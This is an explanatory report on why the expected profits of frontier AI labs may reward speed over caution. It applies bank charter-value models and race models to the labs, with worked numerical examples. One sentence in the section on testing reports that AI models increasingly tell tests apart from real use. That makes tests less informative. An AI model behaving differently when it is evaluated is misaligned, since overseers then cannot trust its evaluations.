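# Winner-take-all profits and the AI race: when expected future profits reward speed instead of caution

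## Profits kept by surviving and profits won by being first

Economists have long studied how the profits a firm expects to make affect the risks it takes today. They have used the idea to explain why a bank with a valuable licence is often careful, because failure would end the profits that the licence brings. In models of patent races, firms compete for a single reward and so have reason to hurry. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, share features with both kinds of firm. They have a great deal to lose, and investors value them largely for future profits, which may go mostly to whichever lab gets ahead.

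Two hypothetical firms are each worth $100 million. One holds a protected concession on a toll bridge and earns a steady $10 million a year. The other is one of three drug developers racing for the same patent. It earns nothing yet, but it has a one-in-three chance of winning the patent, which is worth $300 million. Each firm can take a shortcut with a 5 percent chance of destroying it.

The bridge company could skip an inspection and save $1 million. It would then have a 95 percent chance of being worth $101 million and a 5 percent chance of being worth nothing, or about $96 million on average, so it should decline. The drug developer could skip a safety trial, file earlier and raise its chance of the patent from one in three to 40 percent. Its value would then be 0.95 × 0.40 × $300 million, or $114 million, so on expected value alone it should take the risk.

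Both firms had the same $100 million to lose, but the developer gained more from its shortcut because skipping the trial raised its chance of winning the patent. If a lottery decided who got the patent, skipping the trial would leave that chance at one in three and cut the developer's value to $95 million, so the developer would have the same reason as the bridge company to decline. A firm's *acceptable hazard* is the largest added chance of disaster at which speeding up still raises its expected value. Here it is about 17 percent for the developer and about 1 percent for the bridge company.

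### Rents, prizes and hazards

Economists use *rent* to mean profit above the amount needed to keep capital and effort in a business. Suppose a ferry company runs on $50 million from investors who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. It needs $5 million in yearly profit to keep those investors. If it makes $8 million, its rent is $3 million. High revenue does not imply high rent, since a firm can sell a lot and still lose money.

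*Present value* is what future money is worth today. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now, and $10 million a year forever is worth $100 million. The bridge company's value is calculated this way, assuming its $10 million is what remains after the cost of capital.

*Secure rents* are rents that a firm keeps earning as long as it survives, whether or not it wins any race. The bridge tolls are an example. In banking, *charter value*, or franchise value, is the present value of the future rents that a bank would lose if it failed or closed. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, measure it as a bank's market value minus the cost of rebuilding the bank today. A bank with a market value of $520 million and a replacement cost of $500 million has a franchise value of $20 million.

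*Prospective rents*, or the *prize*, are future rents that a firm gets only if it comes out ahead of its rivals. The $300 million patent is a prize, worth $100 million to each developer while their chances are equal. A market is *winner-take-all* when the leader gets nearly all the rents, for example $290 million out of $300 million, with $5 million for each of two followers. If the split were instead $120 million, $90 million and $90 million, every firm would get at least $90 million, and only $30 million would depend on who won. The *prize share*, the fraction of the rents that depends on who wins, would then be 10 percent, compared with 95 percent in the winner-take-all case.

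A large prize rewards speed only if speed helps to win it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) models the size of the prize separately from the advantage of being early. One of the competing labs always wins the prize, and a number called the *contest sensitivity* sets how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds. At zero, the winner is random regardless of who arrives first. As the number grows, the first lab to arrive becomes nearly certain to win. In Gan's baseline, which lies in between, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three are level. This describes a market in which being early helps but customers can still switch to a later model.

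*Hazard* is the chance, per period or per decision, of a disaster that ends the firm's profits. Each of the two shortcuts carried a one-time hazard of 5 percent. Repeated hazards accumulate. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year. Repeated hazards also reduce present value. If the bridge company ran a 5 percent risk of ruin every year and collected its $10 million at the end of each year it survived, it would be worth about $63 million instead of $100 million.

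### The condition for being paid

Charter value is a claim on future profit, as is the prize for being first. A bank that fails loses the profits it would have earned in later years, and "franchise" refers to those profits in Demsetz and colleagues' definition. Whether a firm already has the money or only hopes for it therefore doesn't explain why some firms are careful and others reckless.

Jie Gan's *Banking market structure and financial stability* (2004) divides a bank's franchise value into rents on its existing business and rents on investments it has yet to make. The models Gan draws on predict that if a shock wipes out the rents on existing business, banks go to one of two extremes. Banks with many profitable investments ahead of them choose the safest course available so that they survive to make them, while banks with few such investments gamble. The prospect of future profits can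 therefore make a bank very cautious even when it has no current rents.

What separates the two kinds of profit is the condition for being paid. Secure rents require the firm to survive. Prospective rents require it to survive and also to beat its rivals. In symbols, a firm's expected value is

value = S × (B + p × Π)

where S is the probability of surviving, B the present value of its secure rents, p its probability of winning and Π the present value of the prize. The bridge company has B = 100 and no prize; the drug developer has B = 0, Π = 300 and p = 1/3. Li Gan gives labs a payoff of this form, with a further discount for the time they take to arrive.

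A disaster wipes out both the prize and the profits a firm would keep just by surviving, so even a firm that cares only about the prize has a reason to avoid one. When moving faster lowers the chance of survival, S, but raises the chance of winning, p, the effect on expected profits depends on how much of those profits comes from the prize and how much p responds. Most firms have both kinds of profit at stake. In Li Gan's baseline, each of three labs gets 1 for surviving and has an equal chance at a prize worth 3, so the prize makes up half of what a surviving lab can expect to earn. Gan assumed that share, and nobody has measured it.

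### The labs, and what speed means for them

Some frontier labs are standalone companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). On these figures, neither company was earning a rent. Yet Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth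 period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). A value that rests mainly on profits not yet earned is called a *speculative valuation*, a term that does not imply the price is wrong.

Other labs belong to companies that earn large profits from other businesses. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, made $40.58 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its search business and related services alone brought in $63.35 billion of revenue. Meta, which also develops AI models, depends on advertising revenue. If a disaster brought down one of these parent companies, its owners would lose an existing business as well as a chance at the profits from winning the AI race. These existing profits are not entirely separate from AI, since $11.12 billion of Alphabet's operating income came from cloud computing,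 where demand for AI drove much of the growth.

"Disaster" here covers a wide range of events. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes a share prospectus in which Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A lab could also lose its profits to something more ordinary, such as a lawsuit or an order to shut down.

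The most basic decision affecting a lab's speed is how it divides its computing power, or compute. In Li Gan's model, a lab can use its chips to serve customers, to do capability research, which trains stronger models, or to do safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. A lab at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and takes 18 months to go from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share for capability research causes only a modest delay, to about 22 months, because compute keeps growing and the slower lab does its later work with more of it. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real lab's progress.

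Testing before release is another form of caution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes the same amount of testing less informative.

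A lab can also slow down or stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms that each pick a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing flat out). In this report, *racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* means holding development to a rate that safety work can match. Huamani reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained pacing to a television interviewer by comparing the company to a car. He said it used to drive at 60 miles an hour, could now drive at 200, and might choose 90 while it works out how to do so safely. By that description, a lab can pace itself and still go faster than before.

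When a lab slows down, it can be hard to tell whether caution or profit motivated it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. But a stolen model would also help a rival, so a lab that cared only about profit might have done the same.

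### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that valuable labs take more care because they have more to lose. Demsetz and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with an imaginary bank, FirstRisk, which starts with little capital and little franchise value. Its owners lend to a risky start-up because they would lose almost nothing if it defaulted. The start-up becomes an industry leader, and the bank's relationship with it becomes very profitable. The owners now have something to protect, so they avoid further risky loans and build up capital. Demsetz and colleagues also extended a 1990 study by the economist Michael Keeley and found less risk at American bank holding companies with more franchise value. By analogy, a lab worth a trillion dollars would be expected to test more thoroughly than one worth a billion, and to be more willing to pause.

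Profits may also fund safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which competition among firms that build on one provider's AI lowers their profits and so limits what they can invest in safety. But the same competition also pushes them to outdo each other on safety, so higher profits do not automatically lead to more safety. A company can also have strong reasons to be careful even when being early is profitable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) discusses the drug industry, where time to market matters a great deal but firms do not generally race to the bottom on product safety. It attributes this to regulation, liability and market forces, which make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

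The rival hypothesis is that a lab's value lies in the profits it would win by being first, which gives it a reason to hurry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that the model assumes firms see enormous value in being first and cannot spend on safety what they spend on speed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) likewise finds that an advantage to moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early. It also finds that a firm may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments for free.

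The hypotheses make different predictions about two labs with the same market value when one lab's value depends on beating its rivals and the other's profits would continue anyway. If having more to lose matters more, the two labs should be about equally careful. If the profits from being first matter more, the lab that has to beat its rivals should accept more risk, provided that speed improves its odds. Evidence that a lab is both valuable and fast doesn't show which hypothesis is right, because the lab may have become valuable by moving fast.

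Both hypotheses also assume that whoever runs the lab is trying to maximise its financial value. But Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote and no economic rights, so the founders could, in principle, choose a slower pace than outside shareholders would like. Mowshowitz (2026), however, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI.

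## Why a valuable licence makes a bank careful, and when it does not

Banks lend mostly other people's money. In many countries a government-backed insurer repays depositors if their bank cannot, so depositors have little reason to ask what the bank does with their savings or demand higher interest from a reckless one. The bank's owners also have *limited liability*, which means they can lose only what they invested. They keep the profit if a risky loan is repaid, but the insurer bears most of the loss if the loan ruins the bank. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the temptation to take risks because somebody else bears much of the cost.

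American banks have had deposit insurance since 1933, yet for decades few of them failed. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, reports fewer than two failures a year in the 1970s and roughly 130 a year between 1982 and 1991, a period that included the savings and loan crisis. If insurance alone made banks gamble, failures should have risen much earlier. To explain the delay, Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, hypothesized that bank charters had once been valuable enough to discourage banks from gambling, until growing competition reduced that value.

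### What the owners lose if the bank fails

A bank needs a charter, the official permission to operate. If the bank fails, the authorities cancel its charter or transfer it to a new owner, and the old owners lose the charter value.

The economist Alan Marcus put this into a formula in 1984, and *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) restates it. On the day an inspector checks the books, a bank has assets worth A and debts of B. If A is less than B, the owners get nothing. Otherwise they get A − B + C, where C is the value of the charter. Suppose the debts are $100 million and the charter is worth $20 million. The owners get $21 million if the assets are worth $101 million, but nothing if they are worth $99 million. That $2 million fall in assets would cost them $21 million, so they have good reason to keep assets well above debts.

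Marcus took the value of the charter as given. In later models, it comes from the profits the bank can expect to make, so anything that lowers those profits also weakens the bank's reason to be careful today. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000), a bank attracts deposits by offering an interest rate and then chooses between a prudent asset and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return but pays more when it succeeds. The regulator cannot see the choice in advance, but at the end of each period it sees the result and closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full.

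The bank stays prudent as long as

extra profit from gambling this period ≤ chance that the gamble fails × value of the charter

where the charter is worth whatever the bank could expect to earn from then on by staying prudent.

### A bank with $1 billion in deposits

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in insured deposits, pays depositors 4 percent a year and, to keep the sums simple, has no capital of its own. Ordinary loans return 5 percent, which leaves the owners $10 million a year. The bank could instead lend to property speculators. Nine times out of ten these loans return 8 percent, for a profit of $40 million, and one time in ten they lose 30 percent of the money.

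The speculative loans return less on average, turning $1 billion into $1.042 billion, while ordinary loans turn it into $1.05 billion. But the insurer covers the $340 million shortfall when the speculative loans go bad, so the owners' expected profit is 0.9 × $40 million, or $36 million. That is $26 million more over the year than they would make from ordinary loans, but it comes with a 10 percent chance of losing the charter. Once the charter is worth more than $260 million, the gamble is no longer worthwhile, because a tenth of the charter's value exceeds the $26 million gain.

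This bank's charter is worth much less, so the owners gamble. At an interest rate of 10 percent, its $10 million a year is worth $100 million, like the bridge company's tolls.

Now suppose the law caps deposit rates at 2 percent. Ordinary loans earn the owners $30 million a year, and the charter is worth $300 million. A year of gambling has an expected profit of $54 million, which is $24 million more than ordinary loans earn, but the expected loss of charter value is $30 million, so the owners stick to ordinary loans. Gambling becomes the better choice for them when the deposit rate rises above about 2.5 percent, where the charter is worth about $245 million.

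The two cases differ only in the rate the bank pays on deposits, not in the owners' greed or the gamble itself. Competition tends to push that rate up. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, fierce enough competition pushes it so close to the return on prudent assets that the charter is worth almost nothing, and then every bank gambles. A bank that plans to gamble can also draw customers away from careful banks, because it expects to earn more on each deposit and can afford to pay a higher rate.

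Regulators usually respond by making owners put in more capital, which absorbs losses first. Hellmann and colleagues find that this has two opposing effects. Owners with more of their own money at stake have less to gain from a gamble. But capital is expensive, so requiring more of it lowers future profits and therefore the value of the licence. For banks that care enough about the future, the second effect is larger, and a higher capital requirement makes gambling more tempting.

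The change from prudence to gambling can also be abrupt. In Suarez's model, a bank's charter can lose value for years without visibly affecting its lending, until one more small drop makes the bank switch straight from safe to risky. He suggests this as a reason why solvency problems appeared so suddenly in the 1980s. In the model's limiting case of perfect competition, rents are zero, so the charter is worthless and the threat of closure has no effect on behaviour.

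### Keeley's evidence, and what came after it

Charter value does not appear on a balance sheet, so Keeley estimated it with *Tobin's q*, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value. A q above 1 suggests that investors expect rents. He measured the market value of a bank's assets as the stock market value of its shares plus the book value of its debts (Furlong and Kwan 2006, *Sources of Bank Charter Value*). The bank in the example has $1 billion in assets and $1 billion in deposits. With the 2 percent cap, its shares would be worth $300 million, so its q would be 1.3.

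Keeley studied 85 large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Their average q fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. He also looked at laws that limited where banks could open branches, which are useful evidence because a single bank's appetite for risk is unlikely to have changed them. Furlong and Kwan report that q tended to fall when a state let its banks branch more freely within its borders, but that looser rules on branching across state lines had no statistically significant effect.

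The second half of the hypothesis is that banks with less valuable charters took more risk. The published version, Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), tests whether they did so by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. According to Furlong and Kwan, it found that measures of bank risk rose as charter values declined, which agrees with later findings by Demsetz and colleagues.

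Bank values then recovered, which gave economists a second chance to test the idea. In mid-1990, more than half of listed bank holding companies traded below the book value of their equity, a sign of negative charter value. Furlong and Kwan found that almost none did by the end of 2003. If valuable charters make banks careful, the effect should have been clear by then.

Furlong and Kwan followed 626 bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003 and measured each one's risk by its capital, overdue loans, company-specific share-price movements and estimated probability of failure. In the early years, when charters were worth little, companies with higher charter value had lower risk. In the later years this link was weaker, even though the average charter was worth much more.

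Their explanation is that banks had built up so much capital that most were nowhere near closure. In Marcus's formula, a bank whose assets far exceed its debts is unlikely to lose its charter even if it takes slightly more risk, so a more valuable charter changes its behaviour very little. This explanation is plausible and would leave the theory intact. The source of the charter's value may also have changed, with investors now paying for something other than a protected local business.

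### Value that comes from risk or growth

In *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives*, Saunders and Wilson (2001) argue that high-risk activities can create charter value. A bank that minimised its risks would then also limit the value of its charter.

The $1 billion bank is worth $100 million to its owners if it pays depositors 4 percent and makes ordinary loans. If it gambles every year until it fails, it is worth $180 million, because the owners expect $36 million a year for as long as it lasts. An economist who saw only the share prices would calculate a q of 1.18 for the gambling bank and 1.10 for the careful one. The gambling bank does, in a sense, have more to protect, but a 10 percent chance of losing $180 million costs its owners $18 million, less than the $26 million they gain from gambling for another year.

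Saunders and Wilson find that charter values rise in economic expansions because investors price in growth opportunities, and that highly valued banks can then raise equity more easily. Banks with valuable charters therefore also have more capital in good times, but the relationship may reverse in a contraction. A researcher studying boom years could easily attribute the extra capital to bankers' caution when it came from investors' willingness to supply equity.

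The years before the 2008 financial crisis were such a boom. In *Charter value and bank stability before and after the global financial crisis*, Bakkar, Rugemintwari and Tarazi study banks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They measure each bank's own risk and its *systemic risk*, the danger that its troubles pose to the financial system. Before the crisis, higher charter value went with higher risk of both kinds among very large banks and among large American and European banks. This pattern came mostly from the very largest banks and from large banks pursuing fast growth. During and after the crisis, higher charter value went with lower risk instead.

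Fast growth does not necessarily make a bank reckless. In the models that Jie Gan draws on, the prospect of profitable investments gives a bank a reason to be careful. The record before 2008 may differ because the effect depends on whether the opportunities will still be available later. A bank has good reason to be careful now if it can make its investments next year as long as it survives, but it has less reason if it expects rivals to take the business in the meantime. The studies of the boom did not test this explanation, but it fits the kind of bank in which the link between value and risk was strongest.

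Part of the puzzle may also come from using q to measure charter value. Bank deregulation continued through the 1990s, which on Keeley's account should have lowered charter values further, yet q rose a great deal. Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011), in *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk during the subprime financial crisis*, conclude that q is a poor measure of charter value, though it still has some use for ranking banks. They think true charter value was falling throughout, and that the fall contributed to the risk-taking that led to the crisis. If so, the boom years support the old theory, because banks took more risks when they had less to lose, and share prices hid the decline in charter value.

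I would not expect that to rescue the theory completely.

If q can still rank banks, it remains a problem that the highly ranked ones took more risk before 2008. *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) adds more recent evidence from a large sample of American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2023. Higher franchise value, on a standard measure, predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency, so De Nicolò rejects the hypothesis for this sample. *Bank Risk and Bank Rents* (DeNicolo’ and Zotova, 2022) had reached a similar result for listed banks in the United States, Europe and Asia between 1985 and 2017. In that study, a higher q predicted a higher risk of insolvency once q was above 1.

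Keeley's data end in 1986 and De Nicolò's begin in 1995, so each result could be right for its own period. De Nicolò also finds that franchise value rises with rents from pricing power and from government guarantees. Rents from guarantees give a bank little reason to be careful, since a guarantee is worth most to a bank that takes risks.

In the standard models he calibrates, a more valuable franchise does give a bank more reason to be careful. But when he models a whole industry, with imperfect competition and managers who do not always serve the owners, the banks with more valuable franchises are not necessarily the safer ones. The theory is about how the same bank would behave with and without a valuable franchise, whereas the data compare different banks, which also differ in their costs, guarantees and opportunities.

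### Safe profits that pay for a gamble

Some of the companies with the heaviest losses in 2008 had excellent businesses. *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) gives three examples. The Swiss bank UBS had a wealth management business that earned a stable return of more than 30 percent on its capital. Within two years, UBS built up a large portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default, and in 2008 it lost over $50 billion and needed a rescue. Washington Mutual had profitable consumer and small-business banking, but it became one of the most aggressive mortgage lenders and lost $22 billion on subprime loans. The insurer AIG, which had been one of only three American companies with the top credit rating, lost more than $100 billion.

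According to the charter-value argument, these companies should have been among the most careful. Martynova and colleagues point out that the argument assumes the size of the gamble is fixed. In their model, a bank has a safe and profitable core business that it cannot expand, but it can borrow to make side investments as large as lenders will allow. The bank has already raised the money for its core business at a fixed interest rate, so those creditors cannot charge more when it later makes a risky side investment.

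Lenders limit how much they lend to the bank because its managers, who own it in this model, could divert its assets for their own benefit. Lenders lend only as long as the managers expect to make more by running the bank properly. A more profitable core business increases what the managers can make by running it properly, so lenders are willing to lend more.

Some illustrative numbers in their equations show how this can override the charter-value effect. A bank with a $100 million core business can borrow for either a safe side investment that returns 1 percent or a risky one that has a 95 percent chance of returning 6 percent and a 5 percent chance of losing everything. If the bank fails, the new lenders are repaid before the older creditors and recover 80 percent of their money. The managers could divert 8 percent of the bank's assets.

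If the core business earns $8.5 million, the risky investment must be at least $11.5 million to be worthwhile, because a smaller one would not make up for the risk to the core profits. Lenders will fund only $2.3 million, so the bank chooses the safe investment. If the core business earns $10 million, the minimum rises to $13.5 million, so in that respect the richer bank is more careful, as Keeley would expect. But lenders will now fund up to $45.5 million, and the bank takes the risky investment at full size.

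The effect is stronger when borrowing is easy and when new lenders get paid first in a bankruptcy, because the older creditors then bear more of the loss. In an extension of the model, a bank may also work harder to make its core business safe because this lets it take larger risks elsewhere. A good record in the main business is then weak evidence about the side business. Alphabet and Meta have a similar structure, since they can pay for AI development out of advertising profits, although AI is more than a side business for both companies.

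There are other explanations for what happened at UBS and AIG. Perhaps they were profitable only because they took risks, or perhaps nobody understood the risks. Martynova and colleagues reply that the high profits came from the safer parts of both companies, and that other research found mortgage lenders knew of the dangers and markets partly priced them. These are fair answers, but three companies that got into trouble are a weak test, because they leave out all the profitable institutions that avoided mortgage securities. The model shows that safe profits can encourage risk, but not how often they do.

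### From bank charters to AI labs

The charter-value argument works best for a bank with a protected business, a regulator that will close it if it fails, and customers who will stay. It weakens when new banks can enter the market and compete the rents away, when owners expect a government rescue and so have less to fear from failure, or when customers can leave quickly. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2023) studies the value that banks get from paying depositors less than the market rate. That value disappears if the depositors leave, and the prospect of losing it can set off a run by uninsured depositors even at a bank whose assets are all easy to sell.

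Rents from new technology tend to be even shorter-lived. Furlong and Kwan say that a bank without market power can earn rents for a while if it has better technology than its competitors, and they cite research suggesting that these rents fade as others adopt it. A lab whose model is the best on the market for a few months is in much the same position. It has rents to lose, but much of them will disappear anyway unless it keeps improving its models.

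The banking models also assume that a successful gamble leaves the value of a bank's charter unchanged. In the $1 billion example, with deposit rates capped at 2 percent, prudence is worth $330 million to the owners at the end of the year, made up of $30 million in profit and a $300 million charter. Gambling is worth 0.9 × ($60 million + $300 million), or $324 million, so the owners don't gamble. Suppose instead that a successful gamble lets the bank take customers from its rivals and raises the value of its charter by just 5 percent, to $315 million. Gambling is then worth $337.5 million, and the owners accept the same 10 percent chance of ruin.

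| What the argument needs | Banks | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| An exclusive licence | Holds where the law limits entry; weakened in the United States as states relaxed their branching rules | Does not hold: no lab has a licence that keeps rivals from developing competing models |
| Closure on failure | Holds when regulators close insolvent banks; weaker when owners expect a rescue | Holds in part: a catastrophe or a court order could end a lab, but an accident that mainly harms outsiders might not |
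| A slow-changing market | Holds for traditional local banking; less so for new financial products | Does not hold for AI models; holds better for a parent company's older businesses |
| No prize for being first | Roughly holds for ordinary lending; doubtful when banks compete for fast growth | In doubt: it fails if an early lead brings lasting profits |

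## How much risk a firm will accept for a chance at the prize

The prospect of winning customers from rivals led a bank to accept a 10 percent chance of ruin that it would otherwise have refused. A lab faces a similar choice if moving faster improves its odds of winning the prize. If the lab's owners care only about expected profit and its rivals don't change their behavior, we can calculate the largest risk it should accept.

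Take a firm with secure rents worth B and a chance p of winning a prize worth Π, which together make it worth B + pΠ. Speeding up raises its chance of winning by d, but adds a chance h of a disaster that destroys the secure rents and the prize alike. The firm's value is then (1 − h) × (B + (p + d)Π). That is more than B + pΠ as long as

h < dΠ / (B + (p + d)Π)

The right-hand side is the firm's acceptable hazard. The numerator is the expected profit that speeding up adds, and the denominator is everything the firm would have at stake if it sped up.

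Suppose the toll bridge company, whose concession is worth $100 million, takes over one of the three drug developers racing for the $300 million patent. The company is now worth $200 million, half from tolls and half from its one-in-three chance at the patent. A shortcut would raise that chance by five percentage points and the company's value to $215 million, but an accident would bankrupt the whole company, including the bridge. The highest acceptable risk of an accident is therefore 15/215, or 7.0 percent. With a 5 percent risk, taking the shortcut would raise the company's expected value to about $204 million, while a 10 percent risk would reduce it to about $194 million.

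### The limit on what a prize can justify

The same shortcut, with other sizes of prize and of secure rents, gives these acceptable hazards:

| Secure rents | Prize of $30 million | Prize of $300 million | Prize of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| $100 million | 1.3% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 1.3% | 7.0% |

Secure rents make the company more careful, as the charter-value argument predicts. With a $300 million patent at stake, a company with $1 billion in tolls accepts about a tenth of the risk that a company with no tolls would.

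A larger prize raises the hazard a company will accept, but only up to a limit. For the company with $100 million in tolls, raising the prize from $30 million to $300 million adds almost six percentage points to the acceptable hazard. Raising it to $3 billion adds five more, but no prize takes it above about 13 percent, because a disaster also destroys the chance of winning. When the prize dwarfs everything else, the company is in effect comparing a 33.3 percent chance of winning with a 38.3 percent chance that is worthless if the company doesn't survive. The ceiling is d / (p + d), here 5 / 38.3, and doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

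The drug developer on its own had no secure rents, so the 17 percent risk it took was already the most it would accept. It would have taken the same risk for a patent worth $300 billion.

Multiplying the tolls and the prize by the same number also leaves the risk a company will accept unchanged, which is why 1.3 and 7.0 percent each appear twice in the table. A company's total value is therefore a poor guide to how much risk it will take. That depends on how much of the value comes from the prize and how much speed improves the odds of winning it.

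A firm that is behind should accept more risk for the same gain in its chance of winning. To gain five percentage points, a firm that already has a 60 percent chance should accept at most a 7.7 percent risk of ruin, while a firm with a 5 percent chance should accept up to 50 percent. A firm that is sure to lose at its present pace, and has no other profits, should accept any risk short of certain ruin. Bostrom makes a similar argument about people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

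These limits apply to one decision at a time. If the bridge company could take five such shortcuts in a row, each adding five points to its chance of winning, the acceptable hazard would fall from 7.0 percent for the first to 5.5 percent for the last, because the company would have more to lose each time. But if it accepted the maximum each time, its overall risk of ruin would be 27 percent. A lab makes many decisions about speed between one generation of models and the next, so a modest limit on each allows a good deal of risk in total.

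### Growth in profit against hazard

The same logic appears in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms deciding how far to develop a dangerous technology. Each firm develops at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. A disaster reduces both firms' profits to zero.

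A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares the percentage growth in its profit with the risk of disaster, and continues as long as the growth is larger. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year and the next step would raise that permanently by 2 percent. If the step carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm can expect about $101 million a year, so it goes ahead. If the risk is 3 percent, it can expect about $99 million, so it stops.

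Doubling all profits doesn't change how much risk a firm should accept, because the firm would gain twice as much from the next step but also have twice as much to lose. A firm should accept more risk if profit rises more steeply with capability, so that the next step adds a larger percentage to its profit. A firm whose next model would raise its profit by 20 percent should accept a risk of up to about 17 percent, while one whose next model would add 1 percent should accept only about 1 percent, even if it earns a hundred times as much.

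In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a larger market makes firms stop sooner. Two firms sell the same product, and better technology lowers their costs. If the keenest customer would pay five times the initial cost of making a unit, the firms develop the technology until they have cut that cost by 40 to 44 percent. If the keenest customer would pay at least nine times the initial cost, neither firm develops the technology. Margins in the larger market are already so high that further savings raise profit by too small a proportion to justify the danger.

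In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms share a prize that grows as the technology improves. If they always split it equally, tied firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit of development, the rate at which the prize grows. If a firm's share also depends on being ahead, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. More generally, the firms always take the technology at least as far as one of them would if its rival had never started. They never take it past the point where a firm tied with its rival would stop even if the rival stood still. For a lab, this means that a rise in expected profits from AI in general is no reason to hurry, but a rise limited to the most capable systems is a reason.

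### Owners who lose only part of the damage

The formula counts only what the firm itself can lose. If the bridge company's accident would also do $1 billion of damage to other people and the company had to pay for all of it, its acceptable hazard would drop from 7.0 to 1.2 percent. In practice it couldn't pay, because the accident would leave it with nothing. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists being judgment-proof among the distortions that can lead firms to take too little care, because it caps what they can lose.

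Debt weakens caution further, as it does in a bank. If the bridge company owes $80 million at a fixed interest rate, its owners' stake is worth $120 million, and the shortcut would raise that to $135 million. The owners still get the whole $15 million gain, but lenders bear part of the loss in a disaster, so the hazard the owners will accept rises to 11 percent. Lenders who expected this would charge higher interest or refuse to lend.

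The calculation leaves out accidents that hurt only outsiders and leave the company in business with nothing to pay. Most models of AI races make the same simplification. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, says in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance could restore some of the missing caution if the government required it for catastrophic risks. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the lab, set conditions and charge more for risky behaviour. But insurance also creates moral hazard, so the outcome depends on how well the insurer can monitor the lab. Trout expects the best results from a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by the AI developers it covers.

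### When holding back would not prevent the disaster

People who work at AI labs often say that if they stopped, somebody else would carry on. Whether this justifies taking more risk depends on what the others would do.

Suppose a rival has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster whatever the bridge company does. The company's expected value is then $160 million without the shortcut and $172 million with it, before counting the shortcut's own risk. Both figures are a fifth lower than before, so the rival's risk does not by itself raise the hazard the company will accept, which is still 7.0 percent.

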